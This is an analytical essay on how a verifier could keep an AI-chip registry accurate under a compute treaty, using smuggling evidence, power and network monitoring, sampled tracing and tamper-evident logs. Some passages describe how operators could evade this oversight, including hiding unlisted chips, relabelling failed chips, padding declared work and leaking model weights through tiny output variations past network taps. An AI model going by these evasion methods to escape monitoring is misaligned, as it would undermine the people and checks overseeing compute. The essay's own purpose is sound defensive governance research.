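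A serial number can lead investigators to the company that built a rack of chips, but they may need that company's help to find the buyer. In November 2026, a Bloomberg investigation of a Shanghai data center, carried by The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, reported that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72 as security for a loan of 96 million yuan. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which exporters have never been allowed to ship to China without a US license. Bloomberg's reporters took the rack's serial number from the bank's filing, entered it into a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had built the rack. Gigabyte declined to tell them who had bought it or when.

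Reporters traced some older Dell servers, which another company had pledged at the same site, one step further. RedState's *Dell Sold the Servers in Singapore* (2026), which retells that Bloomberg story, reports that a person familiar with the sale matched the serial numbers to Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and the servers' route from Singapore to Shanghai is still unclear. A verifier with legal powers could have made Gigabyte answer, at least if Gigabyte did business in its jurisdiction, but it too would have been unable to trace the Dell servers past Aperia.

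Loan papers are good evidence because a borrower wants the bank to believe its chips exist, even if it is hiding them from a regulator. The bank also has a reason to record exactly what the equipment is, since it may have to seize it. But loan papers cover only pledged hardware, and an operator that pays cash leaves none. They can also be vague. Another company at the Shanghai site listed 32 servers with Nvidia H200 chips but no serial numbers, which left Bloomberg with little to trace. Banks may know more in future. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* reports that lenders including Citigroup and Standard Chartered have begun reviewing their data-center clients after the November export rule.

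Customs entries can confirm that a shipment crossed a border, but the importer or its agent fills them in. The Straits Times reports that the same company received a shipment worth $11 million from Malaysia in May 2025. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis", the metal frames of storage servers, at $264,108 each. That is far too much for a frame but within the range for a server with H100-type chips, and the product code on the entry was the one for computing servers. At that price the shipment contained about 42 machines, or some 330 chips if each held eight. To notice them, an official would have had to compare the description with the price and the code.

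C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched systematically for such shipments and found 50, containing restricted Nvidia chips worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Some expensive shipments had suspiciously round declared prices and no recorded weight, freight or insurance value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. A verifier could search for these signs automatically, but they aren't proof by themselves, because honest shippers also make mistakes on forms.

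C4ADS also read Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that buyers often hide such chips inside large orders covering many products and suppliers. An invoice for "laboratory equipment" may include covered chips, so the verifier would have to ask for the itemized version. Contracts can also overstate how many chips a buyer has. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026), which searched similar records, cautions that an award identifies the winning bidder but doesn't show that anyone delivered the goods.

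These searches find only a small part of the trade. The C4ADS shipments were worth $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 450 H100s at $30,000 each, and C4ADS says that its totals almost certainly understate the flow. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Epoch estimated both how many chips had left legitimate supply chains, which gave a median of about 530,000, and how many chips Chinese dealers had sold, which gave about 700,000. The two figures roughly agree, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. Epoch allows that anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of diversion may have been detected.

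Warranty returns could expose unlisted chips, but an operator that understood this would throw its failed chips away. Chips fail at a fairly predictable rate. If 2 percent fail each year, 1,000 unlisted chips will produce about 20 failures, and returning even one would give the manufacturer a serial number that isn't in the registry. At about $30,000 per chip, discarding all 20 would cost the operator $600,000 a year, on hardware worth $30 million. Smuggled chips may never be returned anyway, because Nvidia provides no support or repairs for restricted products, a spokesman says in Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*.

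### Extra chips at a declared site

A verifier that knows the building can compare what the registered chips should consume with what the building actually uses. An H100 alone draws about 700 watts. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, or 1.25 per chip, and cooling and electrical losses bring the total to roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. For the whole operator:

20,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts = 28,000 kilowatts, or 28 megawatts

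If the verifier can predict the two sites' combined consumption only to within 5 percent, the uncertainty is 1.4 megawatts, enough to run 1,000 chips. Checking each site separately works better. Each site should draw 14 megawatts, so putting all 1,000 unlisted chips at Site A would raise its consumption to 15.4 megawatts, 10 percent above the prediction, and the verifier would notice. But an operator that put 500 at each site would stay within the 5 percent margin at both.

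The uncertainty usually comes from converting the power company's meter reading into a number of chips, rather than from the meter itself. A chip waiting for data draws much less power than one at full load, cooling needs more power in summer, and ordinary servers may share the same supply. An operator could also run its registered chips a little slower to offset the power drawn by unlisted ones. To detect 322 unlisted chips across both sites, the verifier would have to predict consumption to within 1.6 percent, which would require good data on how busy the registered chips had been.

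Power use is more useful for detecting that chips are missing from where they are supposed to be. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, drawing on Bloomberg, names the buyer in the Supermicro case as OBON, a company in Bangkok. US officials say that OBON would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-center space for the servers it bought, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers running. That figure is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates the purchases at about 80,000 chips, which would need 112 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. The officials think Nvidia should have noticed, but Nvidia replies that a startup's growth plan is not a red flag and that servers can help a young company raise money for data-center space. Nvidia's reply is reasonable at the time of purchase, since companies do order chips before their buildings are ready. It is much less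 persuasive a year later if the servers have supposedly arrived and the electricity bill hasn't risen.

A cooling log measures much the same quantity as the electricity meter, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, but the weather also affects it. It is mainly useful for revealing that somebody has bypassed the meter. The contractor who installed the cooling can also say how much heat the building was designed to remove, but sensible operators buy spare capacity, so the chips may produce less heat than that.

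Network ports give a more precise count of chips. In a cluster built for training, each H100 usually has its own port on a fast internal network, so the 10,000 chips at Site A should occupy about 10,000 of these. The company that sold the network switches knows how many it supplied, and an inspector can count the cables. Unlike electricity use, the number of ports doesn't change with the season or the workload. However, the total includes spare ports, and an operator could connect its unlisted chips to a separate network with switches from another supplier.

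### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia plans to collect import and power data together, Reuters reported on 12 November in *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data centers would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The government also wants to know who is behind each data center and where it is. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and later shipped them abroad.

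He later narrowed the plan to chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The Digital Ministry is drafting the bill and expects to put it before Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it.

Import figures would show that a company had brought in 5,000 chips, but not whether it still had them. Malaysia already controls exports of American AI chips, so officials there could subtract licensed exports from imports and compare the remainder with the company's electricity use. If the remainder were 5,000 H100s, the company should draw about 7 megawatts. If it drew only 3, officials would have a good reason to visit, even though they couldn't tell from the meter exactly how many chips were gone.

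It is unclear whether they would visit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, variation in chips' power draw and a lack of physical audits could undermine the plan. The Vanguard USA adds that Johari didn't say whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers. Without the chip models, even the comparison above is doubtful, because newer chips draw more power than H100s.

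Rented space adds another difficulty because the landlord may hold the electricity account while the tenant imports the chips. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told a Malaysian newspaper that such landlords may know little about who ultimately uses the computing, The Straits Times reports. The law would need to place duties on both landlord and tenant and require them to use the same site identifier. Malaysia will also bill data centers for all the power capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. This might incidentally help by making it expensive to keep a half-empty hall as cover for chips that have left the country.

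### Chips at an undeclared site

If the 1,000 unlisted chips are in a rented warehouse, the verifier has no expected power use to compare with the meter reading. The chips would fill 25 racks and draw 1.4 megawatts, an ordinary load for a factory. Inspectors could check the chips against the registry only if they knew the warehouse's address.

Satellites can locate very large data centers. Scher and colleagues say that a data center with more than 10,000 H100s usually has a substation, a large footprint and a recognizable heat signature. An operator could bury the power line, but the digging would take a long time and be visible. It could also put the chips in an old aluminum smelter, where heavy power use would not look suspicious. Scher and colleagues propose sending inspectors to all the smelters.

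To find smaller sites, verifiers need tips from people who learn about data centers through their work, such as technicians, electricians, cooling engineers and equipment sellers. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programs have precedents and need no new technology, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices the operator needs and how loyal they are. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect governments to sign such an agreement only if people are widely worried about AI, in which case more insiders would come forward. That may be right about a project with hundreds of staff, but a handful of technicians could install 125 servers, and most of them wouldn't know whether the chips were registered. A verifier could help by letting workers check serial numbers confidentially.

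A published model can also provide evidence of unregistered chips. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* reports an estimate by UnemploymentLabs, which matched Chinese models to Nvidia chip families, that five training runs together required about 12,000 Blackwell chips, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000. A verifier could compare such an estimate with the developer's registry. A discrepancy would at most justify further investigation, because the developer may have rented the chips abroad, and the traces in the model identify the hardware that set its starting values, which may not be the hardware that trained it. The verifier can't use this method if the operator keeps its model private.

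### A census of existing chips

A stock balance needs a correct opening count, and nobody has one for most of the world's chips. To get one, Scher and colleagues propose that governments start before the agreement takes effect, using intelligence and voluntary disclosures to locate large clusters. On the first day, every owner of a cluster above the 16-chip limit would have to report it. Domestic officials and foreign inspectors would go to the biggest data centers to stop anyone from removing chips, and owners would have to accept location tracking on any chip that received a performance or security update. Over the following weeks, officials would check sales records, question construction and maintenance workers, and inspect suspicious buildings. They would also move small clusters into monitored facilities, with foreign inspectors accompanying the larger shipments.

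The order is from large clusters to small ones because large clusters are more dangerous and easier to find. Scher and colleagues also rate how useful each method would be to a foreign verifier at each cluster size.

| | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target for registration | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 |
| Sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
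| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat | No | No |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | No | No | No |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

These ratings are judgments, since nobody has tried such a census. The rating for whistleblowers at 16 chips is hard to believe, because 16 chips fit in two servers, which one person could install alone. The timetable also conflicts with the draft treaty, because the census allows two years for the smallest clusters, while the treaty gives each state 120 days to find and declare all its covered clusters.

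Below 10,000 chips, the physical signs are harder to detect, so the verifier depends mostly on sales records and information from people. The warehouse with 1,000 chips would have to be registered by the tenth day, and satellite images might or might not have shown it.

Even an excellent census would leave many chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, which it equates with about 3 percent of the world's stock. That implies a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. If the census located 99 percent of them, 220,000 would still be missing, eleven times the invented operator's holdings. Many would have failed or been scrapped without a record, but the verifier shouldn't assume that this explains every missing chip. It should keep a list of the serial numbers of chips that manufacturers sold and nobody has registered, and check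 every chip that turns up later against it.

### Tracing chips at random

For new chips, the verifier can avoid the problem of the opening figure by starting at the factory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that an international body register chip factories, relevant chips and data centers, and follow chips from the production line. Checking every handover would be slow, because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor, a shipping company and a leasing firm. A random chain-of-custody check reduces the work by following only a sample of chips.

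The verifier draws serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's production list, which can include chips that an operator has left off its registry. For each number, it asks the manufacturer who received the chip, then asks that company for the delivery record and the name of the next holder, and so on until someone can show the chip. An inspector then tests the chip's identity and looks for its entry in the registry.

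If a manufacturer ships a million chips in a year and 1,000 of them end up at undeclared sites, investigators would need to trace about 2,990 chips to have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of those 1,000, according to the sample-size formula for inspections. Assuming each trace takes two working days, this would occupy 24 investigators for a year. Tracing one of every 1,000 chips shipped would take a third of the work and give a 63 percent chance. Aarne and Petrie use the same rate, and get the same 63 percent, for laboratory testing of finished devices to find a sabotaged batch of 1,000.

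Some traces will end at a distributor that has closed or a buyer that has lost its paperwork. The formula assumes every trace ends in a clear answer, so the verifier has to decide in advance how to count these broken ones. Counting them all as diversions would punish companies that are only careless, but ignoring them would encourage smugglers to sell through shell companies that soon close. A sensible rule would be to investigate a seller whenever several of its traces break. Questions about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, arose in a similar way, when inspectors could not find on site some of the chips it had imported.

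### When suppliers or governments help the operator

Outside records are useful because the people who keep them usually have no reason to protect the operator, though some do. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept in-person inspections, but it and Supermicro often leave these to local salespeople, who benefit when sales continue. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. A dishonest salesperson can put a false customer on an invoice but can't easily remove the chips from the factory's production list, so the verifier would still discover that the chips were missing, though not who had them.

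If the manufacturer helps hide chips, the verifier can't rely on its production list and needs records from an earlier stage of production. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's chips, so its records of silicon wafers could show how many dies Nvidia should have received. But some dies on every wafer are faulty, and outsiders don't know exactly how many, which introduces a measurement error that counting finished chips avoids. If a manufacturer makes a million working chips a year and the verifier's estimate of the faulty share is off by 5 percentage points, more than 50,000 chips could go undetected.

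A government that helps an operator hide chips can control the customs office, the power company and the police, and threaten whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified project will probably have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. This argument is persuasive for a country that imports its chips, because foreign suppliers would still have records. It is much less persuasive for China, where Huawei designs AI chips and the government could influence every company between the factory and the data center.

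A foreign verifier would rely on satellites, its own intelligence services and defectors, and its chances of finding hidden chips would depend mostly on the size of the site. A cluster of 32,000 H100s, enough to reach California's limit of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, would draw about 45 megawatts and need a substation visible from orbit. Reaching the draft treaty's prohibited limit in the same time would take only 322 H100s, which would draw 450 kilowatts and fit in nine racks. If those chips came from a cooperative domestic factory and nobody talked, none of these methods would find them.

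## Matching monitoring records to the chips that produced them

Even if a registry lists every chip correctly, the verifier still needs monitoring records to know what the chips did. Matching those records to chips can fail because a record never arrives, because it comes from a different rack than the registry says, or because someone has changed which chips are in the rack.

### The two-way match

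To catch all three, the verifier has to compare the registry and the records in both directions. Every chip in the registry needs, for every period, either a record or a reason for the gap that someone other than the operator can check. Every record needs to come from a monitoring device that the registry ties to particular chips at the time of the record.

Suppose the registry lists devices M-1 to M-500, one for each of the hypothetical operator's racks. A verifier who goes down the registry and checks that each device has sent records will notice if M-112 sends nothing for a week, but will miss records from an unlisted device, M-501. A verifier who starts from the records and looks up each device in the registry will find M-501 and can then investigate what it is attached to, which might be 40 unlisted chips.

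Monthly totals are a poor substitute for this match. If M-112 and M-113 are both connected to rack 113, all 500 devices still report and the total is correct. The verifier should search the records for duplicate hashes, which may reveal the mistake because two devices that hash the same traffic in the same groups produce identical hashes.

The verifier also has to know which chips a device covered at each moment. Suppose the server with chip 004417 and seven others left rack 87 at noon on 9 June and went into an empty space in rack 112. Each rack had 40 chips for half of that day and 32 for the other half, which makes 864 available chip-hours. If the registry gives only the date of the move, as the sample entry does, the verifier can't tell whether to expect 768 chip-hours from each rack, 960 or something in between. A single move makes little difference, but an operator that moved servers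 every day could use this uncertainty to hide real gaps. The registry should therefore record the hour at which each chip joined or left a device's group.

### One month of chip-hours

In a 30-day month, the operator's chips have

20,000 chips × 720 hours = 14.4 million chip-hours

Suppose the records cover 14.1 million of the month's 14.4 million chip-hours. The missing 300,000 equal about 417 chips running all month. Idle time can't explain the gap, because records include hours when a chip was idle. M-112's record for 10 June, for example, covered all 960 chip-hours in rack 112, although the chips were active for only 912. At 40 percent utilization, 417 chips could perform 4.3 × 10²³ operations in a month. That is less than half the level above which the MIRI draft treaty would prohibit a training run, but 43 times the level at which a run would need approval.

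The operator offers four explanations:

| Explanation | Chip-hours | Evidence | The verifier counts the time as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 spare chips in a storeroom | 180,000 | The verifier's seal on the door is intact | Unused |
| 75 chips on the repair bench | 54,000 | An inspector saw them without power, and the manufacturer has matching repair requests | Unused |
| 75 chips listed as failed | 54,000 | The operator's own repair tickets | Used |
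| M-112 broke down for 300 hours | 12,000 | A power meter shows that rack 112 kept running | Used |

The last column counts unexplained time as used. Otherwise, the easiest way to hide a training run would be to unplug a monitoring device and report a fault. This is hard on an honest operator whose device did break, but counting the 66,000 chip-hours as used means only that a violation could have occurred in that time, not that one did.

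Failure rates can show whether the repair claims are plausible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses a rate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, taken from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, the operator would have about 288 failures in the month. If each one takes an eight-chip server out of service for a day, failures account for about 55,000 of the 108,000 chip-hours the operator claims. The verifier therefore has a reason to go and look for the 75 chips for which tickets are the only evidence.

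The 66,000 unexplained chip-hours are enough for about 9.5 × 10²² operations, less than a tenth of the 10²⁴ limit. However, a training run can stop and resume from a saved copy, so it could use unexplained chip-hours from several months. If the same amount went unexplained every month, the total would pass the limit within a year. The verifier should therefore keep a running total of unexplained chip-hours instead of starting from zero each month.

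Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier can ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious area more closely, carry out more intrusive checks, or switch off some or all of the operator's chips while it investigates. A gap of 66,000 chip-hours with no other sign of trouble would seem to justify the first two.

### Whether the declared work fills the time

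So far the verifier knows only that the chips were under observation for 14.1 million chip-hours. Before it can subtract the explained ones, as compute accounting requires, it has to work out how many of them the declared work accounts for. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The simplest converts declared work into time:

Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

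Suppose the operator declares that all 10,000 H100s at Site A spent the month on a permitted training run of 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can perform at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At 40 percent utilization, the run would need 7.2 million chip-hours, which is all that Site A had that month.

But the operator may have better engineers than the verifier thinks. If the run achieved 50 percent, it needed only about 5.8 million chip-hours. The operator could have used the other 1.4 million, equivalent to 2,000 chips running all month, for something else. An error of ten percentage points in one assumption can hide nearly five times as much computing as all the missing records could.

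The cautious choice is to assume high utilization, so that declared work never accounts for more chip time than it needed. But if the verifier assumes 50 percent and an honest operator manages only 40, 1.4 million chip-hours go unexplained and the operator looks guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume the best efficiency achievable in practice, not a theoretical maximum, and help slower operators reach it. They note that training runs already commonly reach about 50 percent. Rival governments may not want to provide this help, because it would involve transferring technology.

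The second method estimates operations from electricity use. The verifier multiplies the energy the chips consumed by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy, then compares the result with the declared total. The number of operations per unit of energy is hard to know because it varies with the workload, numerical precision and temperature. Training software also repeats some calculations to save memory, so the chips may perform more operations than the declared work requires. The verifier would have to limit how much repetition it accepts.

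The third method compares the pattern of power use or network traffic over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. It could reveal that a supposed chatbot service was a training run. An operator might learn to imitate the expected pattern in less time than the real work takes. Baker and colleagues recommend research into how feasible this is.

All three methods depend on the operator declaring its work honestly, and an operator with something to hide will exaggerate. It might claim to have computed the same answer a thousand times when it computed it once and stored it, so Baker and colleagues propose looking for duplicates. It might submit code full of calculations that it never ran, so they propose examining the code. It might also claim to have used a large model for answers that a smaller one could predict, so they propose demanding the model's intermediate results. They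 consider the padded code the hardest to detect.

Some of the work may not be AI. For a physics simulation, the verifier could re-run short segments between saved states, or the operator could move the job from the covered chips to ordinary processors.

### What each kind of record identifies

The match is only as fine as the records. Some come from a single chip, while others describe a whole building.

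| Record source | Smallest group it identifies | What connects it to the registry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log inside the chip | 1 chip | The chip's serial number or device key | Needs suitable firmware and trust in the manufacturer |
| Software agent | 1 chip | An identifier that the agent reads | Runs on a server that the operator controls |
| Power sensor on a server | 8 chips | A map of power cables | Measures electricity, not the content of the work |
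| Network tap on a server or rack | 8 or 40 chips | A map of network cables | Misses work whose results stay inside |
| Network tap on a building | 10,000 chips | The site's address | Cannot separate one rack's work from another's |

Shavit's snapshot scheme links records to chips most directly. The chip's firmware would take snapshots at random moments, and the chip would either store a hash of each snapshot or sign the hash and send it to the verifier's server. An inspector who later examined chip 004417 would confirm its serial number and read the hashes. The operator would then have to produce a training history that led to each hash.

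These logs are good evidence of what a chip worked on but can't be used to count its hours. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip that ran all month would make about three, and one chip in 20 would make none. The firmware also has no simple way to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so Shavit accepts that some chips would be exempt at first. If the operator exempted 5 percent of its chips, those 1,000 chips could run for 720,000 chip-hours a month, more than twice the gap in the example.

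A software agent such as Nvidia's can report the utilization of every chip without new firmware, but the operator could alter the server it runs on. A power sensor controlled by the verifier avoids that problem. A meter on each server's power supply would show which of the operator's 2,500 servers were on, and Baker and colleagues consider this enough to count chip-hours. It would not show how hard the chips were working, since utilization can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent.

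A network tap, which copies or hashes the data passing through a cable, gives the best evidence about the content of the work, but the amount of data it must handle depends on where it is placed. A tap on each chip's own connections would have to handle about a terabyte a second and would require new hardware close to the chip. Connections between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second, so a tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The ordinary network that brings in requests and carries out answers is much slower, so recent designs put the taps there.

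Combining two cheap sources may be better than relying on one expensive one. The agent identifies the chips, and the meters provide an electricity total that the operator didn't write. If the agent records 912 chip-hours of activity on rack 112, and the meters on its five servers show about as much electricity use as that activity should require, the operator could only have faked the activity by falsifying both records in the same way.

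### One record from the cable to the rack

Cankaya worked on both recent designs. The fingerprinting paper, which he wrote with four colleagues and which is hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a tap on every link between a data center and the outside world. His MIRI working paper extends the idea to smaller groups of chips and describes how a verifier would later examine the records. With both designs, we can follow one record from start to finish. Suppose M-112 is a tap on the only ordinary network link into rack 112.

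1. Two customers send requests to a model running in the rack. The answers are 120 and 70 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and each token leaves in its own packet.
2. M-112 computes one hash for every 150 packets, without recognizing what is in them. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The other 40 tokens fall into the next hash.
3. The hash goes to the verifier, with a copy to the operator, and both note when it arrived.
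4. The operator stores the requests and answers, and adds an entry to a manifest, a list of what it claims each hash contains.
5. Weeks later, the verifier picks this hash at random. The operator gives the data to computers in an isolated room at the site, including computers that the verifier trusts.
6. Those computers rebuild the 150 packets and check that they produce the same hash. They then run the model again to see whether it gives the same answers.
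7. The verifier assigns the work to rack 112.

The Cankaya working paper describes three ways a check can fail. If the data are missing or produce a different hash, the operator has failed the challenge. If the model gives different answers, the operator may have lied about the work or described its software wrongly, or the equipment may be faulty. If the two sides' computers produce different results, no result leaves the room until somebody has investigated.

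Nothing in the first six steps identifies rack 112. The hash contains no serial number or network address, because the fingerprinting design hashes the contents of packets and leaves out their headers, where the addresses are. The manifest may name a rack, but the operator writes the manifest. Without a chip identifier, the verifier can take the last step only because the hash arrived from M-112, a map of cables and servers shows M-112 on the cable to rack 112, and the registry lists the 40 chips that were in the rack at that hour.

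The working paper's evidence can attribute each run of a model only to the group of chips behind the tap, although the paper claims it can identify the hardware that performed the run. Cankaya expects such groups to contain a few hundred chips when they are answering customers' requests. If M-112 covered eight racks, the record would belong to some of their 320 chips, and the verifier would have to rely on the operator to say which ones.

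Training makes the groups much larger. Chips training one model constantly exchange data over a separate, faster network, which neither design taps by default. If all 10,000 chips at Site A work on one run, the smallest group with no untapped connections to outside chips is the whole site. A record can then show that the run took place at Site A but not that chip 004417 took part. The verifier therefore largely loses the ability to match records to individual chips for training, the activity that most proposed rules try to limit, and has to rely on the number of chips at the site and on compute accounting.

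Neither paper addresses the registry's hardest problems. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared chips from their scope and assume that guards or sensors prevent data from bypassing the taps. The working paper assumes that somebody has already installed the equipment correctly and watches the cabling continuously, so it assumes the map is correct. It leaves compute accounting to other researchers' work, which had not yet appeared.

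An operator could also send hidden results out past the taps. When a model runs again on different equipment, tiny differences in rounding can change its answers, so a verifier has to tolerate some mismatch. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of secret data in each token within that tolerance. At their assumed 2,000 tokens per chip per second, the invented operator's 20,000 chips could leak 4 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in about 23 days without leaving a gap in that month's records. This is a worst case in which every chip is busy answering requests and the operator controls all the answers.

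### Testing the assignment

The verifier should test the map. The direct way is to follow the cables on foot, which is tedious but possible for 500 racks. It is quicker to send a new random number to chip 004417, which signs it with its device key and returns the answer through the rack's ordinary link. The operator then supplies the other packets in the same group, and the verifier checks that the group's hash matches the one from M-112. If it matches a hash from M-113 instead, the map is wrong.

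The operator could sign the answer in rack 113 and forward it through rack 112. If the only path between the racks ran through their taps, the number would also appear in M-113's records. But the fast training network would provide another path, so the verifier would have to disconnect it during the test or accept that the challenge had identified only the site. A correct answer also confirms the match only at that moment, since a technician could move the cable an hour later.

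A memory challenge tests where data is stored. Suppose the operator claims that a customer's model is running in rack 112. A probe on the rack's link requests randomly chosen pieces of the model and times the replies. According to Cankaya, reading a server's own working memory takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server adds one or two microseconds. On carefully tuned equipment, the normal variation in timing is about a tenth of that delay. If the model is in rack 113, the replies should be measurably late.

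The same method can show that a rack has no room in memory for anything else. The verifier fills the memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it. A hidden model would have to be erased or it would slow down the answers. The test would take tens of minutes for a group of a few hundred chips, or hours if it included the solid-state drives. Stopping every chip for half an hour once a month would take 10,000 chip-hours from the operator, or 0.07 percent of the total. The test would show what was in memory at that moment but not what the chips did the week before. It also can't tell one H100 server from another with the same amount of memory.

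Sampled re-execution, the sixth step in the trace, tests whether the declared work could have produced the record. If 300 randomly chosen records all pass, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent are false. For the invented operator, 1 percent is 141,000 chip-hours, or nearly 200 chips running for the month, if each record represents the same amount of work. About 3,200 checks would lower that limit to 0.1 percent, or 20 chips. As with registry entries, sampling can't reveal missing records.

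Re-execution can also test whether a record is assigned to the right model of chip. To reproduce an answer exactly, the verifier needs to know the model of chip, the AI model's weights, how the operator divided the work between chips, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. Different models of chip round numbers differently, so if the operator did the work on a B200 and declared an H100, the last digits of the verifier's result should differ from the original. But re-execution relies on all H100s rounding in the same way, so it can't show which H100 did the work.

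### Working parts and untested designs

Several of the components are already in use elsewhere. Cankaya reports that the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 network devices made by Arista to capture and timestamp trading traffic. Researchers at Rice University have converted a network switch into a device that removes hidden messages from packet headers and timing. Storage also appears affordable. Scaling down the fingerprinting paper's estimate for 100,000 chips suggests that the invented operator would need about 250 petabytes a year to keep all its outgoing traffic. The hard drives would cost around €4.5 million, less than 1 percent of the price of the chips, even though the estimate assumes very wasteful packaging of the data.

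The tap is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation processed about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/2,500 of the capacity of a typical link at a data center's edge. They point to faster equipment that performs similar tasks, but say the setup still needs empirical validation.

Exact replay is slightly more developed. Cankaya's software reproduces the rounding of Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, though he calls it a proof of concept and has not made it efficient. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun experiments with filling and checking memory. To confirm the map, a memory challenge would have to distinguish one server's memory from another's. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a timing probe on the network can do this.

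Compute accounting is at a similar stage. Baker and colleagues say that several problems in inferring a chip's activity from outside have no complete solution. They think external monitoring suits rules for which a small share of undeclared computing is not a major concern. It would therefore not suit the draft treaty's approval limit, which four unlisted chips could reach in 90 days.

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, perhaps with one server running a model, one tap and one server for verification. This would be a useful test of hashing and replay, but not of the assignment of records to chips, because with only one server running a model, the tap could not be attached to the wrong one.

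## Detecting changes to the registry and the hardware between inspections

The registry and the hardware both change between inspections, and the verifier has to tell honest changes from dishonest ones. Suppose a technician moves chip 004417 from rack 87 to rack 112 on 9 June. If she records the move that day, it is a legitimate update, and if she forgets until 20 June, it is a late correction. If the verifier asks in July why rack 87's records fall short, and a manager edits the June entries to supply an answer, he has rewritten history. Putting a different chip in the slot without changing the registry is a physical alteration.

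An ordinary database may contain the same text after an update, a late correction or a rewrite, so the verifier may be unable to tell which occurred. The operator can avoid this by recording each change as a new, timestamped line in a log and never overwriting anything. Each correction names the line it corrects, and applying all the lines in order gives the current registry. The verifier can then see which corrections were late and count them. A few each month are normal, but 200 in the week before an inspection would need explaining. Cryptography can show whether anyone has rewritten the log, but the verifier needs seals, cameras and people to detect tampering with the hardware.

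### The life of a replaced chip

Suppose chip 004417 fails. Large operators already automate much of the response. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet of thousands of chips in which a background program checks every server and bars new jobs from any that fail. A second system tries to fix the failed server by rebooting or power-cycling it, or refers it to the vendor. A repaired server must pass a stress test of 2 to 2.5 hours before returning to work. An operator like this already has most of the entries in the table below. The registry would add evidence from outside the repair team and a second signature from someone other than the technician.

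| Step | New entry | Evidence | Second signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | All eight chips in server 3 out of service, with the hour | Error log, and a drop in the server's power use | The verifier's power meter |
| Removal | 004417 moved from slot 5 to the repair store | Camera footage, serial number, number of the seal on the bag | A storekeeper who doesn't report to the technician |
| Replacement | Spare chip 018802 moved to slot 5 and tied to M-112 | Stress-test result, answer to a fresh challenge | The spare's device key |
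| Dispatch | 004417 has left Site A | Transfer approval, delivery note, unbroken seal | The carrier, then the manufacturer on receipt |
| Repair | New board and serial number, same device key | Repair record | The manufacturer |
| Return | 004417 in the storeroom as a spare | Delivery note, answer to a fresh challenge | The storekeeper |
| Disposal, if the repair fails | 004417 destroyed | Identity check, footage of the destruction | An inspector |

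If the manufacturer keeps the failed chip and sends a different one, the operator has to close the failed chip's entry and open one for the replacement. A dead chip can't sign a challenge, so a dishonest operator could put 004417's label on some other dead chip, send that one in and keep 004417 running. The manufacturer's repair engineers are best placed to catch this because they can examine the silicon.

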